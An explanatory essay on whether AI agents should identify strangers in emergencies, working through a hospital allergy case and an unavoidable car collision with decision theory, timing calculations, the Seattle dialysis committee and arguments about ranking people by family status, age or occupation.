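# Real-time identity lookup by AI agents in urgent decisions

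## What an identity lookup involves

An identity lookup means working out who a person is and retrieving records about them. People do this routinely, as when a nurse reads the name on a driving licence and searches the hospital's files, or a police officer radios in a number plate. Software can now do much of this too, including AI agents, which choose and carry out actions such as database queries without a person approving each one. An agent that encounters a stranger in an emergency could therefore try to find out who the stranger is and use the answer to decide what to do. Whether it should do so depends on what the information is for, how often such lookups go wrong, whether the answer can arrive in time, and what law and ethics allow.

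Two cases show the range of the problem. In the first, an ambulance brings an unconscious patient, alone, to an emergency department. The doctors suspect a severe infection and want to give a penicillin-family antibiotic, which can kill someone with a serious allergy to it. Nobody present knows the patient's allergies, but the hospital has an agent that can search medical records. In the second, a self-driving car comes round a bend and finds two people in the road, too close for it to stop. It will hit one or the other. Its cameras can see both faces, and databases somewhere hold the two people's ages and jobs and whether they have children.

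The collision case is based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) argued that this is a poor picture of automated driving. The bystander makes one choice and knows the result of each option, whereas a car makes a long series of small decisions, each based on incomplete sensor data and probabilities. The collision case is still useful here because it sets the tightest deadline a lookup could face.

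### The five steps

A lookup begins with a cue: a face, a number plate, a phone, an identity document or a name spoken aloud. A plate leads to a vehicle and its registered keeper, who may not be the driver, and it can't help identify a pedestrian. A phone leads to whoever pays for the contract. Darkness, motion blur or an oxygen mask can obscure the cue. The cue may also belong to someone else, as when a patient is wearing a friend's jacket with the friend's wallet in it.

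The next step turns the cue into an identity. For a document, this means reading a name. For a face, it usually means a one-to-many search, in which software compares one image (the probe) with every image in a stored set (the gallery), scores each pair for similarity, and returns the people whose scores pass a threshold. Unlocking a phone is simpler because the software checks one face against one enrolled owner. A one-to-many search can find only people who are already enrolled. It can also name the wrong person, and raising the threshold makes that less likely but causes the search to miss more people who are in the gallery.

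Once a name is known, the lookup must still find the right record. A large hospital may hold files for several people called Maria Garcia, and one of them may have a second file under a married name. Record linkage means deciding whether two records belong to the same person, or whether a record belongs to a particular person, typically by comparing names, dates of birth, addresses and similar details. It can fail by joining records of different people (a false link) or by not joining records of the same person (a missed link).

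To retrieve the fact, the agent then needs permission to open the record and has to find the right entry. In an emergency, getting permission may mean using an override that the hospital logs and reviews afterwards. The entry may be out of date, and an empty allergy field may mean either that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked.

Last, a person or machine acts, as when the doctor switches to another antibiotic or the car turns its wheels. At this step, an agent can give the fact too much weight, use it in a way nobody intended, or act on it too late.

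If each of the four steps before the action has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only about 81%. Finding the wrong person is worse than finding nobody. When the search finds nobody, the doctors have only lost time, but if it finds the wrong Maria Garcia, they may read "no known allergies" in a stranger's file and give the penicillin with more confidence than before.

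A hospital wristband with a record number lets the agent skip identification and most of the linkage. If the patient wakes up and can talk, the lookup is unnecessary, at least for the allergy.

### Treatment facts and ranking facts

A treatment fact is a personal fact that changes which action would help that person, such as a penicillin allergy or the use of blood thinners before an operation. A ranking fact is a personal fact used to prefer one person over another, such as having children. A quick way to tell them apart is to imagine that only one person is present. The allergy matters just as much when the emergency department has only one patient, but whether a lone pedestrian has children makes no difference, since the car should try to avoid her either way.

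The two kinds of lookup also differ in who benefits. Fetching a treatment fact normally benefits the person whose record the agent opens, but fetching a ranking fact about each of two people leaves one of them worse off, and neither can know beforehand which. An unconscious patient would probably agree to a search for allergies, but it is much harder to presume that both pedestrians would agree to a comparison of their families.

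Many facts can be used either to help a person or to choose between people. Age helps to set a drug dose, but a hospital could also use it to decide who gets the last ventilator. A poor prognosis may change which treatment is best for a patient, and it may also count against that patient when two people need one bed. Nobody can therefore permanently sort database fields into harmless and dangerous ones, so a rule for agents has to cover the purpose of a query as well as its content.

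The patient case depends mostly on treatment facts and the collision mostly on ranking facts, but each can involve both kinds. A pedestrian's deafness is a treatment fact for the car, because sounding the horn will not help. A hospital faces a ranking problem when it has two unconscious patients and one free operating theatre.

### How much time there is

A lookup has to finish while its result can still change an action, and that deadline can come well before the emergency is over. The figures below are orders of magnitude.

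| Situation | Time before the choice | Steps that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable collision | About a second, and less for a swerve | Sensing that a person is there, then acting; no identification, linkage or retrieval |
| Disaster triage | Tens of seconds per casualty | Sensing, and identification from a document or wristband; linkage and retrieval only in the background |
| Ambulance dispatch | Minutes | All five, if the caller can give a name |
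| Resuscitation | None for the first actions, minutes for later ones | All five, while the team works |

The collision leaves little time to act. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) needs almost 14 metres to stop if its tyres can brake or push sideways at no more than 7 metres per second squared. If the two people come into view 10 metres ahead, the car hits them after 0.94 seconds at about 26 kilometres per hour, even with full braking from the first instant. If it swerves without braking, it covers the 10 metres in 0.72 seconds and needs 0.53 seconds of that to move one metre sideways. That leaves roughly 0.2 seconds to see the people, choose a direction and start turning.

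A remote lookup would have to send an image out, wait for a search, and then query at least one more database with the result. If the car delayed braking by 0.3 seconds to wait for the result, it would strike at about 38 kilometres per hour instead of 26. It could search while braking, but tyres braking at their limit have no grip left for steering, so the answer would come too late to use. Roff points out that the scene also changes while a vehicle is processing its sensor readings.

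A car could identify people before any danger arises, rather than in the second before impact. It tracks pedestrians for some seconds before it reaches them, and in principle it could look up each one routinely. But a fleet of such cars would identify everyone on every street, all day, for a choice that almost none of the cars would ever face.

Even if the car knew everyone's names, it would lack the facts that matter most. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes observes that nobody knows in advance what other road users will do or what injuries a given impact will cause. Gerdes calls a system that claims to weigh such outcomes instantly "practically impossible". Gerdes proposes that the car do everything it can to avoid the person who created the danger, without swerving into anybody else. This rule requires no such calculation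 and no personal facts. Gerdes also concedes that makers cannot entirely escape trolley problems by declining to program them, because the car will do something in an unavoidable crash whether or not anyone planned it.

Disaster triage is slower but still leaves little time for lookups. START, a method widely used in the United States, is meant to sort each casualty in under a minute by checking whether the person can walk, is breathing, has adequate circulation and can follow simple commands, none of which requires knowing the person's name. Twenty extra seconds per person would add ten minutes across thirty casualties, and some of the last people assessed might not survive the delay. A search that runs in the background would avoid this delay, since its result can wait until the casualty reaches the treatment area.

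In ambulance dispatch, the caller can often supply the patient's name or the allergy itself, and the crew's journey gives an agent several minutes to find a record. In resuscitation, chest compressions have to start at once, whoever the patient is, but personal facts begin to matter a few minutes in. A patient on dialysis may have a dangerously high potassium level, which calls for specific drugs, and some patients have formally refused resuscitation. For the suspected infection, guidelines call for antibiotics within about an hour in the most serious cases, which is ample time for a search if somebody starts it early.

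### What agents can do in late 2026

By autumn 2026, large companies were offering personal agents to consumers. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September for tasks such as scheduling, travel and budgeting, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each dot has its own cloud computer, works around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch notice, *dots のご紹介* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers on a cheaper plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the agents can now sign in to websites through a password manager. Meta's rival agent, Muse, orders groceries and phones customer service lines for its owner, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Meta is also bringing Muse to camera glasses.

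These products only partly fit the definition of an agent, because they ask for approval before some important steps. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its owner bought has dropped in price, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. The products act most freely when finding and reading information, which is most of what a lookup involves.

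The information such an agent can reach depends on whose accounts it holds. Given a stranger's name, a passer-by's agent could search the open web and perhaps find an employer or family photographs, but it would have no access to the stranger's hospital file. An agent inside the hospital's system might have that access. So the agent most likely to be at the scene can get ranking facts more easily than treatment facts, even though treatment facts would help the patient more.

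A single vehicle can contain both an agent and much simpler controls. Yu, Frank and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility*, distinguish autonomy, the ability to carry out a task without outside control, from agency, the ability to interpret goals, weigh alternatives and use outside tools. On their illustrative scale from 0 to 4, automatic emergency braking is at level 0, and the use of external tools begins at level 2. The function that acts in the last second before a crash is therefore at least two levels below the part of the vehicle that might query a database.

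Their paper also describes a passenger who has a heart attack in a self-driving vehicle, a case much closer to that of the unconscious patient. Yu and colleagues argue that if the passenger does not respond, a vehicle with high agency should infer what is happening and seek outside help. The passenger's identity may be easy to establish, since a robotaxi company normally has an account in the rider's name, though one person can book for another. Linking that account to a medical record would be harder.

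### Whether self-driving cars identify pedestrians

No company that runs self-driving passenger cars is publicly known to identify pedestrians by name, and the companies' publications suggest that they do not. Waymo, a robotaxi operator, says on its help page *Cameras inside the car* that its exterior vision systems are "not designed to use this data to identify individual people". In the privacy policy it updated in August, Waymo (2026) acknowledges that data about members of the public may include faces and number plates, but does not mention face recognition. Tesla gives a narrower assurance. In its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, it promises that the exterior recordings it uses to train its driving software stay anonymous and unconnected to the rider's Tesla account, but that promise does not address pedestrians.

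Uber collects road footage to train other companies' driving systems. In *Responsibly collecting roadway data*, it commits that neither Uber nor its partners will use the footage to identify, track or profile anyone, and the partners' contracts forbid it. Uber still leaves faces unblurred because, it says, eye contact or a quick turn of the head helps predict whether a pedestrian is about to cross. A driving system can use these cues without identifying the pedestrian.

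This is the companies' own account of their systems, and outsiders cannot easily check it. The cameras already capture the cue, so the account suggests that the missing pieces are a gallery and a reason to search it.

The main exception is the DPR-02, a driverless police patrol vehicle. Dubai Police put it into service at an outdoor attraction in October 2025, and a command centre can monitor and control it remotely (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). Ali reports in *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* that an upgraded version compares faces and number plates with lists of wanted people and vehicles. It sends alerts about suspected crimes to the police operations room, where officers decide what to do. Neither account links face matches to steering or braking. An earlier Dubai patrol vehicle with face recognition had a top speed of 5 to 7 kilometres per hour,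 according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Police Boost Residential Security with Self-Driving Patrols*. At that speed a vehicle can stop within a step or so, so it would rarely have to choose between two pedestrians.

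## When looking someone up improves a decision: the theory

Learning a fact improves a decision only if it could change what somebody does. Learning that a patient is allergic to penicillin may save the patient's life if the doctor is about to inject it, but makes no difference if the doctor has already chosen an antibiotic outside the penicillin family. In decision theory, the value of information is the average improvement in a decision from learning a fact before making it.

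The decision analyst Ronald Howard showed how to calculate the value of information in *Information Value Theory* (1966). His example was a company bidding for a building contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The most the company should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid in advance is the difference between the profit it can expect if it knows that figure before bidding and the profit it can expect if it doesn't.

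### Good's theorem

The same comparison works for a lookup. Let s stand for a possible state of the patient (allergic or not), P(s) for its probability, a for an action, and u(a, s) for how good the result of that action is in that state. An agent that acts at once picks the action with the best average result, which is worth

V(act now) = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

An agent that looks first sees some result e, revises its probabilities to P(s | e), and then picks an action. Averaged over everything it might see, this is worth

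V(look first) = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s)

The value of information is the second quantity minus the first.

*The requirement of total evidence* (Schurz, 2025) gives a small example. The chance of rain is 20%. Taking an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. With no further information, taking it is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 on average, so it is better to leave it. A falling barometer raises the chance of rain to 95%, which makes taking the umbrella worth 2.8. If the barometer has not fallen, the chance of rain is 15% and it is still better to leave the umbrella. These figures imply that the barometer falls on one day in 16. Checking it changes the decision only on those days, so checking is worth 2.8 ÷ 16, or about 0.18, on average.

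In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility (the average that both formulas calculate) for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly. The proof is short. Let a* be the best action without looking. After seeing a result e, the agent picks whatever is best given e, and that cannot be worse, given e, than a*:

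maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a*, s)

Multiplying both sides by P(e) and summing over all possible results turns the left side into V(look first). On the right, the terms P(e) P(s | e) add up to P(s), which leaves V(act now). Looking first is therefore at least as good as acting now, because an agent that has looked can still do what it would have done anyway. It is strictly better if some result that might occur would make another action better than a*. Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem before Good did, in two unpublished pages from the 1920s that Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*.

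As Schurz points out, the result holds for every utility function, so it does not determine whether a fact used to rank people may count. If having children should carry no weight in a choice between two people, learning who has children does not improve the choice, however fast and accurate the search is.

### What the theorem assumes

The information has to be free, and Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now* that this means losing no time or opportunities, as well as spending no money. Looking also has to leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this condition with a film in which Costello, of the comedy duo Abbott and Costello, must keep a match dry until it is needed, but checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

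The agent must also weigh the evidence correctly and then choose the best action, and it must know beforehand that it will do both. The evidence can be unreliable. Ahmed and Salow describe someone who can hear a free tip about a horse race before deciding whether to bet. Even if the tipster is often wrong, the tip can't make the bettor worse off on average, as long as the bettor estimates how often and adjusts for it. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves that extends the theorem to uncertain evidence in general, provided the agent regards its own later confidence as justified. For example, it must now expect an allergy to be real in 90% of the cases in which it would end up 90% sure of one.

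An agent that believes whatever it reads breaks this condition. When it finds a record of an allergy, it becomes certain of the allergy, although it should be only fairly confident because the record might belong to someone else. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, shows that agents that take signals at face value can do worse with more information. In one example there are three states, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. A bet wins 1 in the middle state and loses 1 in the others. The agent recognises the middle state when it occurs, but in either outer state it can't rule the middle one out, because it doesn't infer that it would have recognised it. In an outer state it therefore compares a 3/7 chance of winning with a 2/7 chance of losing, and bets. It bets in all three states and loses 1/7 on average. An agent with no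 information would decline the bet and lose nothing.

Geanakoplos also proves that extra knowledge is safe for such agents exactly when three conditions hold. One is that the agent never rules out the true state. An agent that trusts the wrong person's file breaks this condition whenever the file and the patient differ. For any agent that breaks one of the conditions, there is some decision in which more information makes it worse off.

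Even a careful agent may be unable to tell what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand, 60 unmarked positions, and an observer who can judge the hand's position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the observer can narrow it to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so "even" seems more likely, although 53 is odd. Looking misleads the observer in the same way at every position. If bets on odd and on even each cost 60 cents and paid one dollar, the observer would always buy the losing one after looking. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether evidence works like this. But an agent can face a similar difficulty in practice if it sees a face match without knowing whether the photograph was clear enough for the usual accuracy to apply.

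### An allergy and a refusal of resuscitation

Two invented examples show how much the weight given to errors matters. In both, the agent finds the right record with probability q, and that record is accurate. Otherwise it finds a random stranger's record. The agent always acts on the record it finds. Losses are in arbitrary units, and a correct decision has zero loss.

In the first example, 5% of patients are allergic to an antibiotic. Giving it to an allergic patient costs 100, and withholding it from anyone else costs 10. Without a lookup the best policy is to treat everyone, which costs 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average. (Withholding it from everyone would cost 9.5.) With a lookup, the loss is zero when the record is right. When it belongs to a stranger, there are two ways to go wrong:

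- The patient is allergic and the stranger is not, so the agent treats: 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75.
- The stranger is allergic and the patient is not, so the agent withholds: 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.475.

The expected loss is therefore (1 − q) × 5.225. This is below 5 whenever q is above about 4%, so even a very poor search is better than none.

In the second example, 2% of patients have formally refused resuscitation. Resuscitating one of them carries a loss of 20, and withholding resuscitation from anyone else carries a loss of 1,000. Without a lookup, the team resuscitates everyone, for an average loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. Acting on a stranger's record adds an average loss of 0.02 × 0.98 × 20 = 0.39 from missed refusals and 0.98 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 19.6 from resuscitation wrongly withheld. A lookup returns a stranger's record with probability 1 − q, so its expected loss is (1 − q) × 19.99, which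 is lower than 0.4 only if q exceeds about 98%.

The difference comes from how much harm a wrong record adds to what would have happened anyway. Most strangers have no allergy, so a stranger's file usually leads the agent to give the antibiotic, as it would have without looking. Of the 5.225 units lost, only 0.475 come from changing the decision. The model leaves out the false confidence that a clean record can give a medical team. In the resuscitation case, nearly all the loss comes from changing the decision, because a stranger's refusal leads the team to let someone die who wanted to live.

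The two cases also differ in how sure the agent must be before it departs from its default. Withholding the antibiotic is better once the chance of an allergy exceeds 10/110, or about 9%. That chance starts at 5%, so weak evidence is enough. Withholding resuscitation is better only when the chance of a refusal exceeds 1,000/1,020, or about 98%, and that chance starts at 2%. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) applied this kind of reasoning to medical tests. They used a test's reliability and risks, and the benefits and risks of treatment, to derive two threshold probabilities of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

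An agent that discounts the record by q would not be worse off in the second case. Suppose q is 90% and the record shows a refusal. There is a 90% chance that the refusal is the patient's own, and if it isn't, there is still the ordinary 2% chance that the patient refused. The probability that the patient refused is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 90%. That is below 98%, so the agent resuscitates, and its average loss stays at 0.4, a fifth of the obedient agent's.

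| Chance that the record is the right one | Allergy: average loss | Refusal: agent obeys the record | Refusal: agent discounts the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookup | 5.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 77% | 1.20 | 4.60 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the allergy case, discounting makes no difference at any of these values of q, because even a 77% chance that the allergy is the patient's own is far above 9%.

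### How reliable the whole chain must be

The 77% in the table is the product of three probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the wallet or phone belongs to the patient. If it does, there is a 90% chance that the search names the right person, and if that succeeds, a 95% chance that the agent opens the right file. The chance that the record is the patient's is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77%. Such a lookup removes about three quarters of the expected loss in the allergy case. In the refusal case, it makes the obedient agent's loss more than eleven times as high as with no lookup. For three equally reliable steps to reach 98% together, each must be right about 99.3% of the time.

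These chances apply only to searches that return a record, so a system can raise q by returning a record less often, though it will then help fewer patients.

To discount correctly, an agent has to know q, so it needs the measured error rates of face recognition and record linkage under similar conditions. If it believes q is 99% when it is really 90%, it will obey the refusal and lose as much as an agent that never discounts. Relying on an average q can also increase losses. Suppose nine lookups in ten are 99.9% reliable and the tenth, for a patient with a common name, is 90% reliable. The average is 98.9%, so an agent relying on it would obey every refusal and lose 0.22, compared with 0.4 for not looking. An agent that recognises the doubtful tenth and ignores refusals there would lose only about 0.06.

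The assumption that a wrong record belongs to a random stranger may also be too optimistic. A hospital's files over-represent old and very ill people, who are more likely to have refused resuscitation. If 10% of wrongly retrieved records contained a refusal, instead of 2%, q would have to exceed about 99.6% for obeying a refusal to be the better choice.

### The cost of delay

A perfect lookup is worth 5 units in the allergy case and 0.4 in the refusal case, since it can at most remove the whole expected loss. Any cost of waiting comes out of that gain. If each second of delay costs c and the lookup takes t seconds, it pays only when

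V(look first) − V(act now) > c × t

With the 77% chain, the allergy lookup gains about 3.8 units. If each minute without an antibiotic loses 0.1 units, a five-minute search loses 0.5 and is still well worth making. In cardiac arrest, suppose each second without chest compressions loses 1 unit, a thousandth of the loss from wrongly withholding resuscitation. After less than half a second without compressions, the loss would then exceed the gain from even a perfect record, so the team has to give compressions while the search runs. A refusal of resuscitation found later can still spare the patient part of the unwanted treatment, though the team should be about 98% sure of it before stopping.

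Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, measure the harm of delaying medical treatment in micromorts, a common unit equal to a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. They ask a decision-maker to imagine a treatment that instantly either cures the patient or kills them, and to name the risk of death at which it would be as good as ordinary treatment at a given time. Repeating the question for later treatment times shows how many micromorts each second of delay adds.

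Horvitz and Rutledge used these figures in Protos, an experimental program from around 1990 that worked out how long to calculate before recommending an action. In one test, a patient had either a life-threatening breathing problem that called for dangerous ventilation therapy or a minor reaction that needed little treatment. When delay was very harmful, Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy, because more calculation was no longer worth the wait. When delay was less harmful, it continued for 40 seconds, until it showed that further calculation could not change the answer. A complete calculation would have given the same answer as the 20-second run, though Horvitz and Rutledge say this is not always so.

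Delay can also change which action is best. In their model, when a treatment works less well with each minute, the longer a team waits, the stronger the evidence it needs to justify the treatment's risks. By the time a record arrives, the treatment may no longer be worth giving, whatever the record contains.

Reading the information also takes time. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (2013) worked on the screens that engineers at NASA's Mission Control used to monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. The data were already in the computer, but engineers lost time reading them and could become confused in a crisis. Horvitz and Barry therefore subtract the burden of reading each extra item from its value. An agent that sends a busy doctor only the words "penicillin allergy" may help more than one that sends the patient's whole file.

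In *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) apply Howard's idea to robots that must choose which stored memories to retrieve under time and energy limits. Their rule selects the memories with the highest value as a set, after subtracting a fixed penalty for each one. Valuing them as a set matters because two facts may be useful only in combination. They have not yet tested the full method, and they leave open how to handle cases in which one memory is needed to find another. Identity lookups are such a case, since a patient's name has no medical use until it leads to a record.

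### When a rule against looking does better

The calculations so far cover one decision at a time, but a hospital or manufacturer can instead adopt a rule that forbids certain lookups in advance. For an ideal agent facing a situation that doesn't react to it, Good's theorem implies that forbidding free lookups can't improve expected outcomes and may worsen them. But real agents have biases, and people respond to what they expect an agent to do.

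Even an accurate fact can do harm if the agent using it is biased. A fact that should make no difference to a choice has no value to an ideal agent, but it may influence a biased one. Hiding it removes that risk without making the decision worse. Schurz makes a related argument about hiring. A factory that needs someone strong should test applicants' strength, and once it has the results, an applicant's sex adds no information about who can do the job. By the same reasoning, an agent that needs to know about a patient's allergy should retrieve the allergy, but not the patient's race or address.

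Schurz concedes that this works only when the directly relevant facts are available. If the factory can't test strength, knowing applicants' sex does improve its guesses on average, though the factory will sometimes reject the stronger applicant. Schurz recommends gathering more directly relevant information instead of suppressing indirect clues, but in an emergency there may be no time for that. A rule against using such clues then gives up some accuracy to avoid treating individuals unfairly, and how much depends on the strength of the correlation.

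Manipulation is a separate problem, because Good's theorem assumes that nobody is trying to influence the information. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee fails in strategic settings, where an agent's action can change how likely the various states are. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (Whitmeyer, 2020) studies a decision-maker who can gather facts before hearing from an informed party with its own interests. With three or more states and actions, the extra facts can leave the decision-maker worse off.

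The risk of manipulation is much greater for ranking facts than for treatment facts. If cars were known to spare parents, people would have a reason to get themselves falsely listed as parents in databases, which would make the entries less reliable. An agent known never to consult such entries avoids creating this incentive. Patients gain little by inventing an allergy, because they would usually get a less suitable drug. A malicious relative could still plant a false refusal of resuscitation, which is another reason to require strong evidence before obeying one.

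Some people may also avoid help if they expect an agent to identify them. Someone with an outstanding arrest warrant, an uncertain immigration status or a violent former partner might hesitate to call an ambulance. A case-by-case calculation misses this harm because it counts only patients who have already arrived. Suppose the allergy lookup prevents 3.8 units of harm per patient, and staying away from hospital causes a seriously ill person 500 units of harm. If the lookups kept away more than about one patient in 130, they would do more harm than good overall, even though each one looked worthwhile to the doctors who used it. A total ban on lookups might still be the wrong response, since it would harm allergic patients. If people fear that the hospital will pass their names to the police, a rule against sharing the results could keep most of the medical benefit, provided that people trusted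 the hospital to follow it.

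## Whether family status and similar facts should count: arguments and surveys

Decision theory can't settle whether a ranking fact should carry any weight. In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle had to answer that question when it chose which patients with kidney failure would live, based partly on whether they had children.

### The Seattle dialysis committee

Until 1960, permanent kidney failure was always fatal. That year the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner devised a tube that stayed in the patient's arm, so nurses could connect the patient to a dialysis machine week after week. The clinic that opened in 1962 had three machines, enough for about nine patients, according to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought*. Doctors screened out candidates they considered medically or psychiatrically unsuitable, and seven unpaid, anonymous citizens chose among the rest. The seven were a lawyer, a minister,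 a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

Alexander (1962) described in *Life* magazine how a Seattle committee chose patients for dialysis. The members agreed to weigh each candidate's age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance and future potential. They asked not to know the patients' names. An AI agent would instead start from a face or a name and use it to look up the family details.

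Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. Five candidates competed for two places. The committee chose an aircraft worker with six children and a businessman with three. It turned down a chemist, an accountant, and a housewife whose family couldn't afford to move to Seattle. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. Sanford recounts that the banker suggested passing over the chemist and the accountant because they had already provided for their families. Alexander concluded that a candidate would do best to "father a great many children", throw away all his money, and fall ill when few others had the same disease.

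The members had doubts too. The state official complained that they were making life-or-death decisions almost by intuition. The committee got its information from each patient's own doctor, who knew that it might reject the patient, and some doctors wrote better reports than others. The committee decided to hire investigators, including a social worker and a psychiatrist. At its first meeting, it had discussed drawing straws, and the surgeon almost voted for that.

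The best-known criticism came from David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier in a 1967 law review article. They wrote that the committee judged people by a "middle-class suburban value system", and that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. They accepted that doctors needed wide discretion while dialysis was experimental, but argued that after that, any of the other methods they had considered would be better than comparing candidates' social worth case by case.

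The committee stopped choosing patients in 1971, when state funds, private insurance and donations could pay for everyone medically suitable. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to most people with permanent kidney failure. The kidney programme grew from about 16,000 patients in 1974 to 437,000 in 2007, when it cost $23.9 billion. Spending can also relieve a shortage of hospital beds, but it comes too late to help when a car is about to hit someone.

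Where dialysis is still scarce, hospitals must choose which patients receive it. *Disparities in dialysis allocation* examined a committee's decisions at Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town between 2008 and 2012. Having no dependants made no detectable difference to a patient's chances, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Unemployment cut the odds of acceptance by about 70%, and a poor psychosocial assessment cut them by almost 90%. So a hospital can give family status little weight and still favour people with stable lives. *Use of the 'Accountability for Reasonableness' Approach to Improve Fairness* describes the region's later guidelines, which added public criteria and an appeals process but still weigh social factors along with medical ones.

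Family status can also look like a treatment fact. The Seattle labour leader thought that a large family would keep a patient from giving up. *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, recalls a London doctor who thought that people with a stable marriage, their own home and enough income were best suited to long-term dialysis. But if a machine were available and only one patient needed it, a doctor would hardly refuse treatment because the patient was single, and would instead arrange more support at home. The fact that a patient lives alone is useful for planning care, but it becomes a ranking fact when a hospital uses it to give the machine to someone else.

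### Arguments for counting dependants, age and occupation

The main argument for considering whether someone has children is that a parent's death also harms the children, who lose the parent's care, income and company. The argument doesn't assume that parents are worth more in themselves. *Queue questions*, a paper on the ethics of vaccine priority, accordingly discusses dependants under instrumental values, which concern a person's importance to others.

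If harm to survivors is what counts, however, knowing whether someone has children is not enough, because the harm also depends on the children's ages, the family's savings and whether there is another parent. Such considerations led the Seattle committee to compare widows' chances of remarrying and to consider counting people's savings against them. Databases would also miss many people's dependants. They might not show that a childless woman is the only carer for her disabled brother, or that a man listed as a father has not seen his children for years.

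A supporter of counting family status could answer that a rough guide to the harm is better than none. But a society can help bereaved children afterwards, through pensions, insurance and relatives, whereas it cannot help a person who died because an agent favoured parents.

Even if the argument is right, a lookup would help little in the collision case. Suppose that half of all adults are parents, that a parent's death counts as 1.1 deaths, and that every collision kills one of two random pedestrians. Exactly one of the two will be a parent in half of all collisions, and a car that chose at random would already spare that parent half the time. A perfect lookup would therefore change the result in one collision in four, saving a tenth of a death each time and reducing the average loss per collision from 1.05 to 1.025 deaths.

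A very small delay would cancel that gain. If waiting for the result raised the victim's chance of dying from 10% to 10.3%, it would be better not to look up their identity. In the earlier collision example, braking 0.3 seconds late more than doubled the energy of the impact. Even if a parent's death counted twice as much, a rise in the risk from 10% to 12% would cancel the benefit.

To explore whether age should count, the philosopher Patrick Lin imagines a self-driving car that can swerve into either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother, and that will kill both if it doesn't swerve. Many people would spare the girl, and Lin suggests that the grandmother might insist on it. But he notes that the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, commits its members not to discriminate by age, race or disability. Refusing to swerve would be worse than either choice, and Lin is uneasy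 about choosing at random because there may be reasons to prefer one person.

People who would spare the girl may do so because she has more years left to live, or because they think it fair to give her the chance to grow up, which the grandmother has already had. These reasons lead to different choices when a young person has a terminal illness. Someone who counts the years left would give that person less priority, but someone concerned with fairness between generations would still favour them. Counting years also disadvantages disabled people and poor people wherever they have shorter life expectancies.

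A common defence of using age is that everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, so a rule that favours the young treats people equally over their whole lives. This defence doesn't apply to parenthood. Many people never have children, some because they can't, and a rule favouring parents would count against them throughout their adult lives. Age is also the ranking criterion that least requires a lookup, since an AI agent with a camera can usually tell a child from an elderly woman without identifying either.

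The multiplier argument is that saving rescuers such as nurses first in a disaster may also save the patients they go on to treat. In 2009, a committee advising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention considered this argument in draft guidance on allocating ventilators during an influenza pandemic. As Sanford explains, the committee drew on the Seattle experience and rejected ranking patients by their overall worth to society. It called priority for key workers "highly controversial" and required good evidence that it was necessary and would work. That standard is easier to meet for vaccines than for ventilators, because a vaccinated nurse can stay at work, while one who needs a ventilator is unlikely to return soon.

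Sparing a doctor in a collision saves extra lives only if nobody else can take over the doctor's patients, and evidence of that would almost never exist. The argument for favoring medical workers is stronger at the scene of a disaster, where a paramedic with a dislocated shoulder might be treating casualties again within minutes. But the paramedic's priority there depends on being present and nearly able to work. Rescuers can learn that from a uniform or a quick question, so a database of occupations would add little.

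### Arguments for equal treatment

Rule 9 of the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) prohibits any distinction by personal features in an unavoidable accident. Its examples are age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, and family status would clearly be covered too. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but it allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". German law later banned driverless vehicles from weighing personal features.

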